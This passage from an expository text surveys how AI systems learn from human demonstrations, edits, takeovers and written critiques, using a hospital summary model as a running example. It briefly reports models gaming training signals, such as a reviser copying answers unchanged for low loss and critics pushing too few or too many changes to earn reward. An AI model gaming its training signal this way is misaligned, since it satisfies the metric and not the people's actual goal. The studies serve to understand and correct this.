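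Corrections therefore usually come after some demonstrations. Their main advantage over demonstrations is that they show the learner what to do in situations its own mistakes created. Demonstrations rarely cover those situations, because a good teacher doesn't make the same mistakes.

### How small errors grow

A robot that learns to carry a cup by imitating a person might tilt the cup slightly. It is then in a position that no demonstration included, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Language models have a similar problem because each word they write depends on the words before it. For example, a medical summary that opens with the wrong diagnosis will probably go on to describe the wrong treatment.

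Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Take a task with $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the teacher's demonstrations cover, the learner departs from her choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. It stays in those situations until its first mistake, so the chance of making that first mistake at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every step from then on costs a full point. Adding up the possibilities gives

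$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \varepsilon\,\big[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big] = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ is the teacher's. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the extra cost could be about 5 points in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

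The cost grows more slowly if the learner seldom errs in the situations it reaches by itself and its mistakes are easy to repair. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in the learner's own situations. Suppose also that a teacher who took over straight after a mistake would finish with at most $u$ points of extra cost. We can then imagine the learner acting for the first few steps and the teacher finishing the task. Each further step that we give to the learner adds at most $u\varepsilon$ on average, so giving it the whole task adds at most

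$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

If $u$ is 3 and the error rate is again one in 1,000, the extra cost is at most 0.3 points for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200. But some mistakes can't be repaired. If the robot drops the cup, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the limit again grows with the square of $T$.

To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

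1. Train the learner on demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the version that performs best in a separate test.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one version is guaranteed to stay within the linear limit plus a constant. This requires that some policy available to the learner imitate the teacher well across all the situations that the successive versions visited. The proof also relies on many attempts per round and a bowl-shaped training loss, which large neural networks don't have.

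In a kart-racing game, plain imitation of a human driver did not improve with more laps from the driver, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A learner that only imitated it got stuck whenever it was right next to an obstacle. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but it then received examples of how to get out.

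A very poor learner can waste the expert's answers, because it visits situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert control some steps in early rounds. In the Mario game, withdrawing the expert gradually gave slightly longer runs than withdrawing it after the first round, perhaps because Mario spent less time stuck in one place.

The benefit also depends on how far errors can build up. On a handwriting task in which each predicted character helped to predict the next, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent, because earlier predictions made up only a small part of the input. The hospital's model writes just three sentences and can still see the original letter, so the hospital has less to gain than a team whose model works through hundreds of steps. The general argument still applies to language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues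 (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that outside examples can introduce behaviour a model wouldn't reliably produce by itself, while training on its own outputs improves what it does in the situations it reaches.

### Three readings of one edit

Suppose a model drafts "The patient came in with an irregular heartbeat. The ward doubled the dose of a heart drug." A doctor then adds "Please repeat the kidney test in two weeks." *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train on an edit like this.

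The team can treat the edited summary as a demonstration and use it for SFT. The model then trains on all 25 words, 17 of which it wrote itself. This discards the draft, so nothing in the data shows that the last sentence was the one that mattered. It also treats the edited summary as ideal, even if the doctor left a clumsy phrase in place because she was busy.

The team can also treat the edit as a comparison that the new version won. In DPO, the 17 words that both versions share then cancel out. With $h_\theta$ again standing for how much more probable training has made a text, the difference that DPO tries to increase is

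$$h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) = h_\theta(\text{kidney test, then stop} \mid \text{17 words}) - h_\theta(\text{stop} \mid \text{17 words})$$

The training signal therefore concerns only the choice between adding the kidney test and stopping. (If the doctor had changed the opening instead, the later words would not cancel, because they would follow different text.) This reading discards her approval of the first two sentences. The model can also satisfy the training signal by becoming less likely to stop after the second sentence, even if it then writes something other than the kidney test.

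Finally, the team can measure how bad the draft was by the size of the edit. Misra and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited text, and divide by the draft's length. The doctor inserted 8 words into a draft of 17, so the score is 0.47. A model can learn to predict this score, and reinforcement learning can then favour drafts that need little editing. A draft that she accepts unchanged scores zero, which is useful information that a comparison can't record. But the score discards everything she wrote. It also measures harm poorly. If the draft had said "doubled" where the letter said "halved", the correction would have scored only 0.06.

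Teams can combine an edit with a choice between answers. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, annotators could improve the answer they had chosen. The edited answer then ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. This ranking can teach the model to include something that both original answers omit, such as the kidney test.

### Full edits and partial edits

SFT on edited texts works better when people edit more thoroughly. In Misra and colleagues' theory, $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal answer. Under their assumptions, the edited texts are at most $1-\gamma$ times as far from ideal behaviour as the drafts. Editing therefore removes at least four-fifths of the distance if $\gamma$ is 0.8, but may remove only a tenth if $\gamma$ is 0.1, and a model that imitates the edits will also learn the remaining faults. The limit they prove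 for DPO doesn't contain $\gamma$, because a partly improved text is still better than the draft. DPO instead needs data that cover enough of the answers the model might give.

They tested this with a Llama model that wrote summaries and emails for a simulated user, played by a Qwen model with hidden preferences about style. One kind of user edited each text to meet every preference, and another dealt with only some of them at a time. The training sets had 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. The table shows the average cost of the edits that each trained model's texts still needed from a thorough user, so lower is better:

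| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edited text against draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT improved summaries a lot when the edits were full, but hardly at all when they were partial. DPO worked better with partial edits, but with full edits it made the summaries worse than they were without training. Combining the two losses was by far the best method for summaries, which makes sense if each loss keeps information that the other discards. The combination did poorly on emails with partial edits, though, possibly because the researchers weighted the losses badly.

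These results are only a rough guide for the hospital. The users in the experiments were language models. Some of the models trained with DPO repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output. The researchers also didn't test reinforcement learning on the edit cost, because it was hard to implement. The combined loss is still a sensible starting point, since it uses the same edits and takes no more of the doctor's time.

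*HelpSteer3* found another problem with imitating edits. Its researchers trained a model to revise answers, using human edits of 14,461 answers as demonstrations. The model returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the feedback had pointed out clear faults. People keep most of the words when they edit, so a model can get a low loss by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model on comparisons in which a good edit beat either the unchanged answer or an edit that ignored the feedback. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying, but the revised answers scored only slightly better on a test with difficult prompts (87.0 compared with 86.4), a difference within the margin of error.

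### Letting the teacher choose

Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes a robot arm that accepts demonstrations, corrections and comparisons in any order. The system trains one reward model on all of them and plans a new path after each piece of feedback. When someone pushes the arm onto a better path, the system trains the reward model to score the corrected stretch above both the robot's original one and small random variations on the correction, which the person could have chosen but didn't.

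Fifteen people tested the system, with five teaching each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to a table, keeping the arm away from the user, and scooping and pouring. Each person used four learning methods and gave each one six pieces of feedback. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. It had significantly lower regret than all three alternatives on the task of keeping the arm away from the user. On the other two tasks, it significantly outperformed two of the alternatives, but not the one that imitated the teacher directly.

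Participants judged that the new method had learned best. They preferred it to two of the alternatives but did not significantly prefer it to direct imitation (p = 0.353), and they did not find it easier to teach. Speed may have affected their opinions, since the new method and direct imitation took about 10 minutes and the other two took more than 15.

Participants could have corrected the robot during direct imitation too, but after two demonstrations its behaviour was still so far from what they wanted that they chose to keep demonstrating the whole task. All six pieces of feedback they gave were therefore demonstrations, which suggests that people see little point in correcting a robot that is still far from doing the task.

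In a simulation that held the number of answers constant, the robot did best with all three kinds of feedback. Corrections, alone or combined with demonstrations, worked better than demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this partly to timing, because the robot updated its behaviour after each correction but received all the demonstrations at once. The advantage of corrections may therefore come more from responding to the learner's latest behaviour than from the form of the feedback.

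Neither experiment compared different orders. The default order was demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons. Mehta and Losey justify it with Bıyık and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem assumes that the first kind of feedback would be the same whenever it was given. A correction depends on what the robot has just done, so the theorem doesn't show where corrections belong in the order.

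### From demonstrations to takeovers to reinforcement learning

Recent robot projects often use corrections as a bridge between imitation and practice. A prominent example is Recap, a method from the company Physical Intelligence that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe. It trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the method has these steps:

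1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, with a person taking over in some attempts to correct mistakes, and record whether each attempt succeeded.
3. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. Use its predictions to label each of the robot's actions as better or worse than a threshold, and label every human correction as better.
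5. Train the model on all the data with these labels, then have it produce actions of the better kind.
6. Repeat from step 2 if needed.

When folding varied laundry and making espresso, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as one that had only been through the demonstration stage, and it failed about half as often. For assembling boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with human takeovers. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the starting rate by the end of the second.

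Takeovers don't account for all of these gains. On a simpler laundry task, the robot completed 50 per cent more items per hour after two rounds without any corrections. It also learned from its own attempts alone to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, with a success rate of 97 per cent. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. Takeovers are disruptive and vary in quality, and they do little for subtler aspects of performance such as speed, which the robot can improve through practice.

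*BEE* (Zhao, Yan et al., 2026) shows how a robot can learn more each time a person takes over. It starts with a model trained on demonstrations, then adds a small policy that adjusts the model's proposed movements. An earlier method, RLT, also trains such a policy, but when a person takes over, it replaces the model's proposal in the data with the person's action. RLT's policy therefore trains on inputs it won't receive in use, when every proposal comes from the model. BEE keeps both the proposal and the person's action, so its policy can learn how people change a particular proposal.

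BEE also measures how consistent people's corrections are in each direction of movement. For example, they might always move a charger to the same sideways position but push it in at different speeds. The policy has to stay close to the human correction where people are consistent, and reinforcement learning has more freedom where they vary. With the same amount of practice data for both methods, the success rates were:

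| Task | Demonstrations only | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% |

People also had to intervene less often with BEE on all three real tasks. RLT eventually reached 97 per cent on the charger, but needed about three times as much data. The two methods differ in more than what they record, so we can't tell from the table how much the robot gained from keeping its original proposals. For the hospital, keeping the model's draft next to the doctor's edit requires almost nothing extra and allows all three readings.

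### Corrections that miss the fault

A takeover can also contain bad behaviour. *ROVE* (2026), led by XPENG Robotics, studied this with a humanoid robot that a person controls through motion capture. An operator who takes over just before a failure first has to match the robot's awkward pose, and even skilled operators hesitate or pull back their hands. A robot that imitated these takeovers became hesitant too. It did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, both at erasing a whiteboard and at putting bread into a toaster.

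The researchers therefore split each attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adjustment and the actual recovery. They place the penalty for failure at the end of the adjustment rather than at the moment of takeover, so the hesitation doesn't count as part of a good recovery. A value function then estimates which actions helped, and the robot learns to favour those. Over three rounds, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent with the toaster. Recap's rule of treating every correction as good may be reasonable for a robot arm, which is easier to control, but *ROVE* gives good reason not to use it for humanoids.

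Late takeovers are a problem even if the operator is perfect. Suppose the robot grips a cup badly, carries it across the room and starts to spill, and only then does a person steady it. A robot that imitates this takeover learns how to steady a tilting cup but not how to grip one properly. If the training method penalises the last action before the takeover, it may be penalising the best action available by then. A value function trained on many attempts can help by showing where success became less likely. In the examples that Amin and colleagues show, its predictions fall when the robot makes a mistake. But it needs enough successful and failed attempts to learn what leads to failure.

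With a written summary, the doctor sees the whole draft before she corrects it, so she can fix the first sentence as easily as the last. The more likely problem is that her edits are too small. If the draft describes the wrong condition, she may correct the name and leave an explanation that no longer fits, especially if the draft has influenced her idea of what the summary should say. Annotators may also choose the easiest edits. In *HelpSteer3*, editors who ignored the feedback and followed their own opinions shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them slightly. The researchers suggest that deleting text is easier than writing it.

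The same timing problem also arises when a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a patient's records before writing the summary. A wrong search at the start can spoil the later steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a method in which a stronger model takes over at a randomly chosen step and continues from there. The stronger model doesn't wait for a visible problem, so some takeovers come early enough to show a better way to begin, and others show how to continue from the learner's own mistakes. A doctor could similarly check a few searches at random points, although she would spend some time on searches that were already going well.

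## Written critiques

When the hospital's doctor adds a sentence about the kidney test to a draft, her edit doesn't show whether she wants every test in the summary or only those the family doctor has to arrange. She can settle this by giving her reason in a critique.

A comparison leaves even more open. Suppose two drafts differ in eight ways, such as length, tone and whether they mention the test. The doctor cares about only one of these differences, but the model has no information about which one or which version of it she prefers. That makes 16 possible explanations, or four bits of uncertainty. If she picks the second draft, eight explanations remain, one for each difference. If she also writes a critique naming the difference that decided her choice, only one remains. Without the critique, she would need to make three more well-chosen comparisons to narrow the eight explanations to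 one.

The reduction in attempts can be much larger when a task has many steps. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem whose solution has $L$ steps, with $S$ options for each. A learner that finds out only whether its whole answer is right may have to try nearly all $S^L$ combinations. If a critique points to the first wrong step, the learner can work out one step at a time, in about $L \times S$ attempts. If the critique also supplies the right step, about $L$ attempts are enough. With five steps and ten options, that is 100,000, 50 and 5 attempts respectively. This calculation assumes that the learner guesses blindly and that the critiques are always right, so the reduction is smaller for a model that already has a good idea of the answer.

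The learner also has to be able to use a critique. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), only models with 175 billion parameters accurately revised their text to fit a critique. Models a twentieth that size can now do it, but a model that can't yet write a three-sentence summary gains little from a remark about what its summary left out. This is a reason to use critiques after some demonstrations, even though a critique carries the most information when the learner has learned least about what the teacher wants.

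### From full text to a single score

Training methods differ in how much of a critique they keep. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange them by how far they compress it. If the doctor remarks that a draft left out the kidney test, their four levels look like this:

| What the method keeps | What the model trains on | What the model no longer learns |
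|---|---|---|
| The full critique | The draft, her remark and a revised summary | Little |
| A filter | Only the drafts that satisfy her | Why the other drafts failed |
| A score for each step | A low score where the test should have been | What was wrong there |
| A preference | The draft she liked better | What was wrong, and where |

Scores for individual steps work substantially better than one score for the whole answer, because they show where the mistake is. But they are expensive to collect, and for many tasks it is unclear what counts as a correct step. Tayal and colleagues argue that the loss of detail in preferences is increasingly acceptable, because language models can now supply so many of them. That argument is weaker for a hospital that gets its feedback from one doctor.

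### Training on revised answers

The oldest of the four main ways to train on critiques is to have a model revise its answer using the critique, then fine-tune it on the revision. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* used only 100 human-written critiques to bring a GPT-3 model to roughly human level at summarising. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons for summarisation, but the two projects used different models and tests, so we can't conclude that one critique is worth hundreds of comparisons.

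A larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), found that this method did better than fine-tuning on summaries written by people. Combining critiques with comparisons worked better than using either alone. The two can complement each other, since a critique helps produce a better answer and a comparison shows whether people prefer it.

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to short Python programs. It raised the share of problems that a 6.1-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from roughly 26 to 36 per cent. Training on programs that people had repaired themselves produced a smaller gain, possibly because a model's revision stays closer to the way a model writes, while a person's repair also contains habits unrelated to the fault. If the same holds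 for medical summaries, the doctor may do better to explain a fault than to fix it, provided the model can make the change.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human critic with a model and a list of written principles. Its training went in this order:

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. It criticises its own answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it.
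3. The developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which one fits the principles better.
5. The developers train a reward model on these comparisons and use it for reinforcement learning.

Critiques came before comparisons here to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, which is much the same reason that demonstrations usually come first. People wrote the principles but did not label any answers for harmfulness, although the model still learned to be helpful from human comparisons.

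### Problems that the model failed four times

Fine-tuning on revisions uses critiques to make demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues instead used critiques during reinforcement learning, to help a model with problems it could not solve by trial and error.

They began with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that reinforcement learning had stopped improving. Eight times as many training problems made almost no difference. The model made four attempts at each of about 4,000 mathematics problems and failed all four on 29 per cent of them. The researchers then gave it feedback on its failed attempts and asked it to revise them. One kind of feedback stated only that the solution was incorrect. Another added the right final answer. For the third kind, GPT-4o went through the solution step by step and explained the errors. They repeated the test with two versions of a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The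 table shows how many of the failed problems each model then solved:

| Model | Problems failed four times | Solved after "incorrect" | Solved after the right answer | Solved after a step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 7% | 7% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, before instruction tuning | 17% | 11% | 12% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | 4% | 9% | 11% | 20% |

The figures for "incorrect" are a useful baseline because the model would probably have solved a few of these problems by trying again. An explanation of the errors improved much on that baseline, whereas knowing the final answer barely helped. GPT-4o's critiques achieved this improvement even though it produced a usable one for only 60 per cent of the Qwen2.5 model's wrong solutions.

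However, the critiques did more than point out errors. The example that Zhang and colleagues print also outlines the correct method and gives the final answer, so it is partly a demonstration. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many problems the model would have solved with critiques that only pointed out errors.

The researchers built these revisions into a training method called Critique-GRPO:

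1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a reward system scores and criticises each one.
2. If every attempt fails, the model revises them with the help of the critiques.
3. The method adds a revision to the group of attempts, choosing a correct one if there is one.
4. The model trains on the whole group with GRPO, as if it had produced the revision from the problem alone.

As in a cold start, a model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose the group instead has seven failures, which score zero, and one correct revision, which scores one. The average is 0.125, so the revision is 0.875 above it and each failure is 0.125 below, and the model can learn from the problem again. Seven original attempts to one revision also worked best in practice, since a larger share of revisions made training unstable.

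The next table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. All the trained models used about 4,000 problems:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 33.0 | 56.3 |
| SFT on correct revisions | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| GRPO with scores alone (the better of two versions) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
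| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Critiques helped more when used within reinforcement learning than when used to produce revisions for the model to imitate. But much of the gain over GRPO came from how the method used the revisions. For the Qwen2.5 model, adding randomly chosen revisions raised the average score by 0.6 points, and choosing better ones added 0.7. Giving extra weight to the parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write added another 3.1. When critiques grew from about 680 to 2,080 tokens, the average fell by a point.

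Timing may matter as well. In another run, the researchers waited until GRPO had finished, then collected critiques of the remaining failures and fine-tuned the model on the corrected solutions. The model averaged 43.2, compared with 47.1 when critiques were used throughout reinforcement learning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the GRPO stage included a penalty for diverging from the reference model, and Critique-GRPO drops that penalty.

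No person wrote these critiques. Qwen3-8B did almost as well with its own critiques (68.1) as with GPT-4o's. Mathematics makes this easier because a program can check whether a revision is right. The hospital has no such program, but it could follow the same rule for when to ask for critiques. The doctor would write them only for letters on which every draft fails, and would compare drafts for letters on which some are good.

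### Critiques that train a judge

A team can also use critiques to train the reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a short assessment of two answers and then names the better one. Developers usually reward it for naming the answer that people preferred. But a guess between two answers is right half the time, so training also rewards bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right choice.

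Li and colleagues designed EnGRICH to reward good reasons too, even though only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs come with a human critique. Training has these steps:

1. A large language model turns each human critique into a checklist of key points, such as "Response A gets the dose wrong."
2. A second model learns to write such checklists from the question and the two answers, without seeing a critique.
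3. A third model learns to mark each point as covered, missing or misstated in the judge's assessment.
4. The judge trains on all 60,000 pairs, with rewards for choosing the preferred answer and for covering the checklist.
5. Meanwhile, the checklist writer goes on learning. On pairs without critiques, it earns more for checklists that give higher scores to assessments with the right choice.

If an assessment covers $m$ points correctly, misses $u$ and misstates $e$, its quality is

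$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

and the judge's reward is $1 + 0.5q$ if it chose the right answer and zero if it didn't. Suppose a checklist has four points, and the judge covers two, misses one and misstates one. Then $q$ is 4/7, or 0.57, and the reward is 1.29. A misstated point costs more than a missing one. The judge gets no credit for good points that lead to the wrong choice, which stops it from collecting points while ignoring the preference.

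If the choice is wrong in all eight assessments of a pair, the judge revises one of them using the checklist, much as in Critique-GRPO. After training, the team needs only the judge.

Li and colleagues tested two models as judges on seven benchmarks. The most similar earlier method, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), also learns from human critiques and extends them to pairs without any, but it reduces each critique to a single score:

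| Training of the judge | Human critiques | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with preferences alone | 0 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Critiques reduced to a score | 12,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 12,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Training the smaller judge to imitate human critiques made it worse. Reducing the critiques to a score worked about as well as using preferences alone. EnGRICH scored about three points higher than either, and about two points higher without its revision step. This supports the idea that reducing critiques to a score discards useful information, though EnGRICH also differs from the score-based method in other ways.

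The 12,000 critiques helped mainly because the checklist writer could learn from them and then write checklists for the other 48,000 pairs. When only the pairs with human critiques had checklists, the Gemma judge's average dropped to 67.4, no better than with preferences alone. The judges also gave better reasons when they were rewarded for covering the checklist. With that reward, 17 per cent of the Gemma judge's correct choices rested on unreliable assessments, compared with 26 per cent without it.

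The EnGRICH judge was also better for training a model with reinforcement learning. After 100 steps, a small Qwen model's score for following precise instructions rose from 84.8 to 87.1, whereas it fell to 83.7 with a judge trained on preferences alone.

The researchers also tried 3,000 and 6,000 human critiques. Results improved steadily as the number grew, and even the smaller sets helped somewhat. But 3,000 is a lot for one person, since just choosing between that many pairs of drafts could take all of the doctor's 200 hours. The hospital would do better to start from a public dataset, such as *HelpSteer3*, which supplied the critiques for EnGRICH, and add a smaller number of its own.

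### Critiques that help people judge

A model can also write critiques for people to read before they compare answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did the same for computer code. People preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. It also reported some bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer false ones. These critiques replace some of the careful reading that makes a comparison slow, but the person still makes the decision.

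More recent work has focused on what makes a critique useful. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics without human critiques. A critic wrote four critiques of an answer, and another model revised the answer five times in response to each. A judge model then compared every revision with the original. The critic's reward was the share of revisions the judge preferred, with ties counting as half.

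Rewarding useful revisions raised a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 critic's score on new summaries from 63 to 77 per cent. Training the critic on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves raised it only to 70. For a Llama 3 critic, rewarding useful revisions raised the average over five kinds of task from 76 to 84 per cent, while training on a judge's preferences lowered it to 73. These results suggest that a critique can look good to a judge without helping to improve the answer.

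Rewarding a critic for the revisions it prompts can make it suggest too few changes or too many, as Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found on school mathematics in *Critique-RL*. When they rewarded the critic for every correct revision, it encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone, including wrong ones. When they gave a full point for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one, the critic suggested too many changes, which can easily reduce accuracy. For example, if a model gets 80 answers out of 100 right, a critic that repairs half of the wrong ones but spoils 15 per cent of the right ones reduces the total to 78.

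In both cases, the critic had not learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages, first rewarding it for correctly judging whether an answer was right, then adding a reward for successful revisions. Training in this order improved a seven-billion-parameter model's performance by 9 per cent on familiar tasks and 5.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

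These two experiments measured how well critiques helped another model revise, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would help people. A doctor who reads that a draft omits the kidney test can check this in seconds, whereas a model may follow the critique without checking it.

### When the critique is wrong

Suppose the doctor overlooks the draft's sentence about repeating the creatinine test (another name for the kidney test) and complains that the test is missing. A model that follows her critique will add the test a second time. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to use critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions of their critiques, the model's outputs became increasingly random and its performance fell.

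Self-criticism has a related weakness, because a model that lacks a fact can't detect when its answer gets that fact wrong. Tayal and colleagues report that a separately trained critic consistently does better than a model criticising its own answers. Tools can also supply facts that both models lack, such as the result of running a program. But even an accurate error message can lead to a wrong revision if the model misidentifies the cause of the error.

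Another safeguard is to let the model check whether the critique is right. In EnGRICH, the instructions for revising an assessment describe the checklist as guidance and tell the judge to check each point against the original answers. They don't reveal which answer is preferred or that the earlier choice was wrong, so the judge can't simply switch its choice.

The most direct remedy is to check the revision before training on it. EnGRICH accepts a revised assessment only if it reaches the right choice, and Critique-GRPO gives no reward to a revision with a wrong answer. By contrast, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* chose the revision most similar to the critique, which does not guard against mistaken critiques.

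The hospital can check the revisions by having a doctor compare each one with the original draft, ideally a second doctor who hasn't seen the critique. At Wu and colleagues' speeds, 20 comparisons would take about 80 minutes, including reading the letters. The team could then train only on the revisions the doctor preferred, and keep all 20 judgments for preference tuning.

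## The biases of each kind of feedback, and how order affects them

A second doctor can catch a mistaken critique only if she doesn't make the same mistake. If both doctors like long summaries, they will both approve sentences that nobody needs, and asking them about more letters won't reveal the problem.

Statisticians call random errors "noise" and errors that lean the same way every time "bias". Suppose several doctors score a summary from 1 to 10. Each score is off by about two points at random, and every doctor also adds half a point because the summary is long. The average of $n$ scores then has an expected squared error of

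$$0.5^2 + \frac{2^2}{n}$$

Increasing the number of scores from four to 400 cuts the contribution from noise from 1 to 0.01, but the contribution from bias stays at 0.25. The extra scores make the team more confident in a number that is still half a point too high.

### What demonstrations teach by accident

A demonstration contains facts as well as a way of writing, and SFT trains the model on both. Suppose the doctor writing one knows the patient and mentions an allergy that isn't in the letter. The model can't infer the allergy from the letter, so it may learn to make up plausible medical details.

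Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions. They put each question to a pretrained Google model many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did so, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

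$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. A model that has learned a set of only known facts would score about 44 per cent, and one that has learned an even mixture of known and unknown facts would score about 36 per cent.

Most of the harm came from long training. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts but stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model still correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions it had known best. After 50 epochs it correctly answered 56 per cent of them, which is another reason to stop SFT early.

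*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that training a model on unknown facts damages what it already knows, rather than teaching it to bluff. When half the training facts were unknown, a small Qwen model's accuracy on other facts fell about 15 points from its peak. Models trained on invented facts began to make mistakes about real places if the invented places had realistic names. If the names were random strings of characters, the models made almost no extra mistakes, even after a million new facts, whereas bluffing would have caused errors in both cases. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

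Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so bluffing may still matter for facts it never knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same number of demonstrations but varied how many of the facts in them the pretrained model could recall. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 52 per cent of the claims in the biographies when the pretrained model could recall all the facts in the demonstrations, compared with about 39 per cent when it could recall half or none. But the model trained only on familiar facts had become more cautious rather than better informed. It declined to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two, and it made fewer correct claims in total.

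The letter contains most of what the hospital's model needs, so the risk is smaller. The doctor should still leave out anything she knows only from memory. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing demonstrations that contradicted or went beyond the supplied documents made a model more faithful to such documents.

People also demonstrate behaviour that they don't want from a machine. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues, which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A learner that treats their driving as an attempt at the ideal will infer that they prefer bold driving, and more demonstrations will reinforce the error. A doctor who uses abbreviations to save time may not want them from a model, which doesn't need the shortcut. Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge the results as users.

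### What comparisons reward

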